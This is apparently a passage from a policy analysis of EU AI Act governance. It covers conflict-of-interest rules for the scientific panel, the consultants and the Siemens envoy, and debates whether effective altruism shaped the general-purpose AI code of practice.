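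The European Commission reports that the AI Office is developing a system for scoring external evaluators on their qualifications and independence, including freedom from a provider's "managerial, financial or operational influence". The office discussed its proposal with experts from 19 organisations in July 2026, and the panel has since begun to plan its own work on evaluations. If the AI Office asked the panel for advice on the scoring system, members from Apollo and METR would know better than most which criteria are realistic, but they would also be helping to set the criteria for scoring their own employers and those employers' competitors. They could explain to the rest of the panel how evaluations work in practice and leave the recommendation to others.

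### The consultants who assisted with the code

The AI Office also hired the French consultancy Wavestone, the Italian consultancy Intellera and the Centre for European Policy Studies (CEPS), a Brussels think tank, to help with the code of practice. Bertuzzi (2024) reported in *EU AI Office delegates codes of practice for AI models* that outside consultants would manage the drafting process.

Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl documented that Wavestone, Intellera and CEPS all had ties to companies that the code would cover. Microsoft chose Wavestone in 2023 to help French companies adopt its AI assistant Copilot, and gave it a partner award at the end of 2024, when Wavestone was already working for the AI Office. Intellera belongs to Accenture, which described itself as "a key partner" of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and others. CEPS's corporate members included Apple, Amazon's cloud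 business, Google, Meta and Microsoft. Corporate members paid between €15,000 and €30,000 a year and could comment on CEPS's research priorities.

According to insiders, the consultants prepared meetings, collected questions and reviewed or summarised the written comments. The last task gave them some influence, because the chairs had no staff to do it and a summary can make an objection look marginal without misquoting anyone. But nobody has pointed to a summary that favoured a company, and the chairs could read the original comments.

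EU financial rules require the Commission to reject a contractor whose conflicting interests could prevent it from doing the work independently. Kroet reports that the Commission included a similar condition in its tender, and that the two campaign groups based their complaint to the European Ombudsman on the commercial interests of Wavestone and Intellera. Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management whom the groups consulted, said that ties to companies do not automatically create a conflict of interest, and that it was important to know whether the consultants had declared them and whether the Commission had checked. The public still does not know whether either happened. When the groups asked about the contractors' tasks, Wavestone cited its clients' privacy and the other two did not reply.

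The Commission has been stricter in at least one earlier case. According to the European Ombudsman (2023), it ended a consultancy's contract for a study on merger policy because people might have seen the result as biased. Keating's *EU watchdog slams Commission for appointing BlackRock as ESG finance advisor* reports that, some years earlier, the Ombudsman had criticised the Commission for giving too little thought to conflicts of interest when it hired the investment company BlackRock for a study on banking regulation. Those contractors were to write the studies themselves, whereas the code's consultants assisted independent authors. This difference makes bias in the code's final text less likely, but it does not explain why an individual expert on the panel must publish five years of interests while a company that sorts the evidence does not have to.

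### The envoy from Siemens

The Commission applied a different standard again in 2026, when it appointed Jim Hagemann Snabe as its special envoy for industrial AI. Snabe chairs the supervisory board of Siemens, the German industrial group. According to Bertuzzi (2026), in *Von der Leyen's AI envoy pick draws conflict of interest questions*, the envoy role is unpaid, runs until 31 March 2027 and involves advising the Commission on how to speed up industry's use of AI.

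Snabe promised to step back temporarily from the advisory boards of Google Cloud and C3.ai, which sells AI software to businesses. He kept his post at Siemens, which the Commission did not consider a conflict of interest. Some parliamentarians disagreed, saying that Siemens had tried to weaken the AI Act during the negotiations. Brando Benifei and 40 other centre-left MEPs asked the Commission to publish Snabe's declaration of interests and its assessment of possible conflicts, and to explain how it would prevent one company from gaining undue influence over AI policy.

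Four campaign groups also wrote to the Commission in June, raising Snabe's seats on the boards of Bloom Energy, which supplies on-site power to data centres, and the investment fund Temasek (Engelbrecht-Bogdanov, 2026, *TI EU welcomes EU Ombudsman inquiry into Commission AI envoy appointment*). The Ombudsman opened an inquiry on 10 September. The groups describe it as an inquiry into the appointment, but MLex's *Unanswered query over EU industrial AI envoy's impartiality draws in ombudsman* (2026) describes a narrower step, in which the Ombudsman asked the Commission to make up for its failure to answer the groups' letter. The inquiry does not mean that the Ombudsman has taken a view on whether Snabe has a conflict of interest.

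Snabe would probably not have qualified for the scientific panel. He chairs the supervisory board of Siemens, which is likely to count as a provider of AI systems because it sells industrial products that use AI, and he could hardly claim to be independent of the company. The Commission argues that his job as envoy is different. Its spokesperson Thomas Regnier said Snabe was "there for the other side", meaning innovation rather than regulation.

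This distinction is partly fair. An envoy who promotes AI in factories needs to know how large manufacturers work, and cannot investigate a competitor or read its test results. But advice on industrial policy can also benefit particular companies, for instance through decisions about which technologies to subsidise. The Commission accepted that reasoning for Google Cloud and C3.ai when it announced that Snabe would suspend his roles there, but it has not publicly explained why Siemens is different.

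### Stricter or looser rules

Some older EU bodies have stricter rules than the AI panel. Under a policy adopted in 2017, the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), which assesses risks from food and pesticides, generally requires experts to wait two years before serving if they have worked for or advised a company in the relevant field. The policy also limits private funding to a quarter of the research budget an expert manages. Members of the AI panel have to declare such ties from the past five years, but they face no fixed waiting period or funding limit.

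A two-year wait would lose more expertise in AI than in food safety. A toxicologist's knowledge is still useful after two years, whereas someone who left an AI laboratory in 2024 has no inside experience of models released in 2026. A funding limit would be easier to adopt, because it would allow some industry support while excluding researchers who depend on it. Researchers would have to state the amounts they receive on the form.

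The Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL) wanted the Commission to go further than EFSA. In ICCL's 2024 letter *The hazard of industry influence on the independent scientific panel*, sent well before the call, Kris Shrishak and Johnny Ryan argued that AI companies had spent years funding academics and think tanks to influence regulators indirectly. They thought the Commission could not manage such conflicts and had to eliminate them. They believed it could easily find enough impartial experts, since the EU and its member states already fund excellent academics.

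The letter weakens this last claim by quoting an American competition official who said it was "increasingly rare to encounter a truly neutral academic expert". If he was right, it would be hard to fill a panel of 60 people without any ties, particularly in fields such as the security of model weights, where much of the work happens inside companies. Public funding does not solve the problem, because a publicly paid professor may still need a company's permission to study its best model.

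ICCL has a stronger argument in the case law. In March 2024, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in favour of D&A Pharma, a company whose medicine the Commission had refused to authorise. One of the experts the European Medicines Agency consulted had also worked on a rival product. The procedure itself has to offer sufficient guarantees of impartiality, so the company did not have to prove that this expert was biased. This applied even though the expert had only given advice and the Commission had made the decision.

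The scientific panel has a similar position in the AI Act's procedures. If the Commission fined a company after a qualified alert, the company could argue that a panel member who supported the alert had ties to a competitor. Lax rules could therefore help the companies the panel is supposed to scrutinise, and the Commission has both legal and political reasons to enforce its restrictions.

The argument for looser rules is that strict ones could exclude people with experience testing models. Kai Zenner had urged the Commission to recruit people who had tested models independently of their makers, but even independent testers usually need the makers' cooperation. Without them, the panel would rely more on companies' own descriptions of their models and might miss a misleading answer that an experienced evaluator would catch. Ties to several competing companies may also be less of a concern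 than dependence on one, since an evaluator that was lenient with one client would damage its reputation with the others.

Shrishak and Ryan suggested that if the Commission could not find enough experts without conflicts, it could invite experts with conflicts to join the Advisory Forum, whose members may represent interests. There they could still explain how companies test their models, but they could not vote on alerts or read confidential documents as rapporteurs. The AI Office would lose their help with the tasks where their experience is most useful, such as checking a company's test results. It could partly make up for this by hiring evaluators case by case, after checking their ties to the one company under investigation.

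## The charge that effective altruism shaped the expert advice

Effective altruism is a movement whose members try to use evidence and reason to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers. It goes back to 2009, when the Oxford philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill founded Giving What We Can, whose members pledge at least 10% of their income to the most effective charities.

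Many adherents have since turned to AI. Forlini (2026), in *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, reports that they think the technology could greatly advance humanity but has a good chance of destroying it unless people find ways to keep advanced systems obedient. Part of the movement also believes in longtermism, which Asterisk's *The “TESCREAL” Bungle* defines as the view that the long-term effects of our actions are among the most important considerations in ethics. Longtermists often value an outcome by multiplying its size by its probability. By this calculation, if extinction would prevent a trillion future lives, lowering its probability by one in ten thousand is worth as much as saving 100 million people, which is more than any measure against biased recruitment software could achieve.

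### An accusation against officials

The charge that effective altruism influences EU enforcement comes from *Is effective altruism's catastrophist risk agenda shaping EU AI enforcement?* (Bertuzzi, 2026), an article published on 25 March by MLex, a regulatory news service. Bertuzzi reported that many officials in the AI Office's safety unit had links to effective altruism, and that the movement's focus on catastrophes was gaining influence and could affect how the Commission regulates AI companies. He described a tradition of AI ethics that starts from human rights as the rival approach.

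No comparable article about the code's chairs or the scientific panel seems to exist. A month after the code came out, Chatham House described the main disputes over it. These included privileged access for American companies, the speed of the drafting and weaker protection of fundamental rights, but not effective altruism.

The argument extends easily to both groups, however, because the AI Office picked the chairs, gave them legal advice and now helps to run the panel. In its strongest form, the charge is that a few wealthy donors built up the small field of research on catastrophic AI risk, and that the EU then recruited its officials, drafters and advisers from that field. On this account, nobody had to bribe or instruct these people, because they sincerely believe that engineered pandemics and uncontrollable AI matter most. They therefore wrote, and now help to enforce, rules about those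 dangers, and gave less weight to discrimination and other harms that already affect people.

In Washington, the movement's name has become an insult. The US Department of War posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism" in September 2026, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth accused the movement of "sanctimonious rhetoric", as Forlini reports. Trump administration officials use the label to argue against AI regulation in general, whereas European critics of the movement mostly want stricter rules on other harms. The American attacks give European experts a good reason to avoid the label, but they don't make Bertuzzi's report less accurate.

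### What a link can mean

A "link" to effective altruism can mean anything from belonging to the movement to sharing one of its worries. The clearest evidence would be a person's own statement that they belong. No official, chair or panel member seems to have said this in the debate about the EU's rules, but that is weak evidence that none of them belong, because the label attracts attacks.

Employment is easier to document. Campos introduces Markus Anderljung, a vice-chair who worked on the safety and security chapter and now sits on the panel, as coming from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a British research organisation. Open Philanthropy, a foundation with roots in the movement, has funded much of the research on AI risk. It lists four grants to GovAI from November 2024 and February 2025, when the chairs were drafting the code. The grants total more than $4.4 million, including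 one of almost $3 million for general support.

The grants show who helped to fund an organisation Anderljung worked with, but not what he believes or that the donor tried to influence the code. Open Philanthropy's *GovAI General Support (November 2024)*, which describes one of the smaller grants, mentions neither the code nor the EU. But an organisation can spend general support largely as it likes, so the foundation may have indirectly funded some of the unpaid drafting without anyone planning it.

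A personal grant or fellowship would be a closer tie. Müller and Spielkamp give an American example in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a position paper by the human rights organisation AlgorithmWatch. An Open Philanthropy fellowship placed an adviser with a US senator who later became one of four senators leading the Senate's work on AI policy. Müller and Spielkamp compare this to a foundation placing an adviser with an MEP who then chairs the committee that writes the EU's AI law, but they do not cite an actual European case.

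Agreement about risks is the weakest evidence, because people can reach the same conclusion for different reasons. In the discussion *The EU Is Asking for Feedback on Frontier AI Regulation* on the forum LessWrong, an employee of an AI safety organisation wrote that AI safety was, if anything, over-represented in the EU, and called almost all the chairs "respected governance researchers". These comments suggest that people who work on AI safety were happy with the appointments, but not that the chairs shared a philosophy.

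The AI Office's difficulties in hiring may also explain why many people with such views work there. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reported that the office's recent job advertisements offered $55,000 to $120,000, while technical staff at leading AI companies can earn millions. The office could hire only EU citizens, and one researcher called the pool of European AI talent "very small". Someone who turns down a company's salary to work in Brussels probably cares a lot about the subject, and fear of a catastrophe is one common reason to care. The pay may therefore favour people with strong convictions, even if the office doesn't seek them out.

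### Concern beyond the movement

The most direct reply to the charge is that the Parliament and the Council had adopted the AI Act's text on systemic risk before the AI Office appointed any of the chairs. The Act's definition of systemic risk favours dangers that weaker software does not pose, and Recital 110 mentions chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, offensive cyber capabilities and problems of control.

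The same recital mentions discrimination, disinformation and threats to privacy. The Act can therefore account for the catastrophic risks on the code's list, but not for the drafters' decision to leave discrimination off it. A critic could also trace the movement's influence back to the Act, because people worried about advanced AI had campaigned to keep rules on these models in it. But that would be a criticism of the legislators who accepted their arguments, not of the experts who later had to apply the text.

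Governments and the public now share much of the concern. According to Uuk, the EU has backed a proposal by Finland and Norway, signed by 20 other countries, for an international body to monitor AI safety. In November 2026, the Commission's own ethics advisers, the Ethics Advice Mechanism, published *The next phase of artificial intelligence*, which gives advice on governing AI for safety and security. In a Politico poll that Forlini cites, 63% of Americans saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity. Most of this evidence dates from after the incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic in the summer of 2026, so it can't show how widely people shared the concern in 2024, when the chairs began their work.

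The experts also had varied backgrounds. Marietje Schaake had been an MEP, Matthias Samwald teaches at a medical university, and the four people responsible for transparency and copyright did not lead the work on systemic risks. Ten of the panel's 60 members belong to ELLIS, the network of machine learning researchers. These backgrounds make it unlikely that the movement's members were a majority in either group, but a minority with strong views and relevant knowledge can still have a lot of influence.

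Campos offers a different explanation for the method in the safety chapter. He says the chemical, nuclear and aviation industries deal with very different hazards but arrived at much the same steps: identify a risk, analyse it, decide whether it is acceptable and, if not, reduce it. The drafters adapted these steps to AI, and a person can find them sensible without being a longtermist.

### Which harms get attention

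The human rights critics do not deny that AI could become very dangerous. Müller and Spielkamp write that AlgorithmWatch takes long-term risks seriously, and they accept that future people matter. They object to how effective altruists and longtermists set priorities.

The critics first object to the assumption that AI more capable than humans will inevitably arrive. They argue that once policymakers accept this, they discuss how to make such systems safe and stop asking whether anyone should build them, for what purpose and under whose control. Policymakers then treat the arrival of these systems as certain in every other decision, although governments could promote or prevent it.

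Müller and Spielkamp also distrust the calculations. The probability that AI wipes out humanity comes from asking experts for their opinion, not from repeated trials, as it would for a coin toss. If the number of future lives at stake is large enough, even a tiny and very uncertain probability outweighs any present harm. The method also favours dangers with a short and simple causal path. Violations of human rights could weaken democracy, and weak democracies might be unable to cooperate against a global threat. Müller and Spielkamp consider this route to disaster about as plausible as an AI system that pursues the wrong goals, but say longtermists give it much less attention.

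The deepest disagreement is about rights. In many ethical theories, a right limits what others may do to a person, however large the benefit elsewhere. For example, an employer may not discriminate against a few applicants even if doing so would help many others. A calculation that adds up benefits has no obvious way to include such a limit. Relying on such a calculation therefore means taking a side in moral philosophy, though it may look neutral because almost everyone wants to avoid extinction.

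The critics add that a focus on distant catastrophes suits AI companies. In their view, the companies keep their profits as long as the systems remain controllable, and profits would no longer matter if humanity died out. But rules on discrimination or energy use cost the companies money now.

Finally, they argue that this way of thinking receives "outsized resources". They put Open Philanthropy's spending on AI safety research at $336 million. The European AI & Society Fund, which supports groups working on the social effects of AI, has awarded €13.6 million contributed by 20 foundations since 2020. Open Philanthropy works worldwide and the fund only in Europe, so the totals aren't directly comparable. But the largest of the four grants to GovAI was worth about a fifth of everything the fund has awarded.

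The European AI & Society Fund's *Who's funding AI & Society work in Europe?* (2023) called the groups in this field "small and financially precarious". Two-thirds of the groups the Fund supported also received money from at least one of its partner foundations, and many expected to reduce or end their work on AI if the Fund's grants ran out. Only one reported accepting donations from companies. Groups like these could hardly spare an employee for ten months of unpaid drafting, though a human rights scholar with a university salary could have applied to be a chair as easily as a computer scientist.

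Müller and Spielkamp do not discuss the code, and some of their objections apply to it better than others. The drafters did not rank risks by the number of future lives at stake, but they did require companies to estimate the level of risk. In a made-up example from Campos, a company puts the odds that someone misuses its model to kill more than a thousand people at between 1% and 10%. The critics consider such numbers falsely precise. A wide range at least shows the uncertainty and gives the AI Office a specific estimate to question, but the method works much better for deaths from a weapon than for a loss of dignity or political trust.

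The claim that catastrophic risks are convenient for companies is only partly right. Google and Microsoft did lobby to make the assessment of discrimination optional. But the code also contains a security rule that is expensive for companies well before any catastrophe. According to Campos, the code calls for them to protect their models' weights against all thieves, including their own employees, except states. He thinks Anthropic had recently dropped insiders from its own standard partly because protecting against them in time was too hard.

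### Testing the charge against the text

If the drafters' outlook had decided the code's content, the text should differ from one that followed company demands or the wording of the Act. The table compares what we would expect to see under each explanation.

| Feature of the code | Fear of catastrophe | Company lobbying | Wording of the Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control always count as systemic | Expected | Partly expected, since some companies already tested for them | Expected |
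| Discrimination is on the main list in the first two drafts | Not expected | Not expected | Expected from Recital 110 |
| Discrimination leaves the main list in March 2025 | Expected, but earlier | Expected | Possible under the definition |
| Outside experts must evaluate models, with exceptions | Expected | Not expected | Allowed but not required |
| The final text makes companies examine risks to fundamental rights | Not expected | Not expected | Expected |

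The dispute centres on the removal of discrimination from the list, and the chairs' outlook alone explains that poorly. They had included discrimination in two earlier drafts, and their basic convictions are unlikely to have changed by March. Their outlook may still have made them more willing to drop discrimination than, say, biological weapons when companies or officials objected.

The requirement for outside evaluation is better evidence for the charge. The Act would have let the drafters accept internal tests, but they made the requirement stricter in March 2025, against the wishes of Google and other companies. People who fear a catastrophe have a strong reason to distrust a company's own safety tests. But people who simply distrust companies would also want outside evaluation, and the policy organisation interface had asked for independent assessment too.

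Other changes do not fit the simple version of the charge. Automated AI research, in which AI systems help to build their successors, is a major worry for people who fear losing control of AI. It had its own entry on the first draft's list but not on the second's. Campos reports that chairs publicly suggested raising the Act's threshold for systemic risk tenfold, to 10^26 operations. The change would concentrate the rules on the models most likely to cause a catastrophe, but companies with smaller models would welcome it just as much.

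The companies' influence is also hard to separate from the movement's. The LessWrong commenter thought that, apart from copyright, most of the code matched the companies' existing safety policies. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act’s GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang and colleagues, 2025), which Campos co-wrote, compares the third draft with such policies in detail. If the drafters borrowed from the companies, they may also have borrowed ideas that effective altruists had brought into those companies. *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It* (Williams, 2026) criticises the movement for growing too close to AI companies, which is almost the opposite of Hegseth's complaint.

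Other critics focus on the companies' influence. In *How Brussels reproduces Silicon Valley technosolutionism*, Oleart and Flores Moleón (2026) compare the code with the AI Act and the EU's 2019 ethics guidelines. They warn that large technology companies could capture a system in which companies share responsibility with regulators, and that the EU relies too much on technical solutions to social problems. Yet Meta objected to the code's second draft, complaining of "regulatory overreach" in a confidential paper, according to Corporate Europe Observatory.

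The wording of the Act best explains the code's final text, because it accounts for both the named catastrophic risks and the duty to examine risks to fundamental rights. The chairs' outlook probably affected the emphasis, above all on outside evaluation, and perhaps which risks they defended hardest. That is far from showing that effective altruism decided what the code says. It also tells us little about the officials Bertuzzi wrote about, because their influence will show mainly in which companies and risks the AI Office investigates.

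### Grants on the form, convictions off it

The panel's declaration form requires experts to list any money their institutes received from Open Philanthropy in the past five years. Foundation money does not disqualify anyone, because the Act requires independence from AI providers, and a foundation that develops no AI is not one. ICCL's letter about the panel also focused on industry money and did not mention effective altruism.

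Convictions are harder for the form to capture. Someone who gives a tenth of their income to charities under the Giving What We Can pledge may be more committed to effective altruism than someone whose institute once received a grant, but the form's questions about money cover only what experts receive or own. Experts must also declare roles in which they defended an opinion on behalf of an organisation, which would reveal campaigning but not privately held beliefs. The form's catch-all question lets experts decide whether to mention a belief.

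Officials have good reasons not to ask experts directly about their beliefs. EU data protection law treats philosophical beliefs as sensitive data, and the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights forbids discrimination based on belief or opinion. An official would also have trouble using the answer, because an expert's job includes having a view on which AI risks are serious, and a panel without such views would have little advice to give.

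Excluding everyone with foundation money would not produce balance either. Many human rights groups avoid corporate donations and depend on a few foundations, so a ban would affect them at least as much as it would affect GovAI. Publishing the size of each grant would be more useful, because readers could then see whether an institute depends on one donor. The chairs of the next code should have to publish the same information as the panel's members.

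### Balance as a selection criterion

The Commission's published criteria for the panel do not mention balance between views of AI risk. In *Europe needs a more strategic approach for tackling AI risks* (2026), CEPS, a think tank that assisted with the code, described the debate over these risks as increasingly divisive. A panel that leans heavily to one side may therefore have trouble persuading the other, even if its advice is sound.

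The Advisory Forum balances commercial and non-commercial views by having a co-chair for each. In November 2026, its members elected Laura Lázaro Cabrera of the Center for Democracy and Technology Europe as the non-commercial co-chair and Catarina Santos Nunes of the Portuguese company Starkdata as the commercial one, according to Uuk. This works because anyone can check whether a member comes from a company. Balancing researchers between a "catastrophe" and a "human rights" side would be harder, because there is no similar way to check which side they belong to, and many would reject both labels.

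Reserving seats for each side would also make it awkward for members to change their minds when the evidence changed, because the Commission would have appointed them to represent one view. Zenner argued that individual members could have ties to industry as long as the panel was "impartial as a group". This is a better standard, and the Commission could apply it to opinions too, by looking at the panel as a whole without sorting its members by viewpoint.

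The most practical way to do this is to balance the experts' fields of research. The AI Office could have required at least one of the nine people who wrote the safety chapter to have a record of research on discrimination or fundamental rights. Officials can check that from a list of publications, without asking what anyone believes. The call for the panel partly did this by mentioning discrimination and fundamental rights assessments, but the Commission set no minimum number of members for any field.

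A mixed panel will find some decisions harder. Specialists in biological weapons who want a qualified alert may have to convince colleagues who think such dangers already get too much attention. This could delay a justified warning, but it would also make it much harder for a company to dismiss the alert as the work of one movement. For ordinary opinions, the panel could publish dissenting views alongside the majority's, so that the AI Office could tell disagreements about the evidence from disagreements about which harms matter most.
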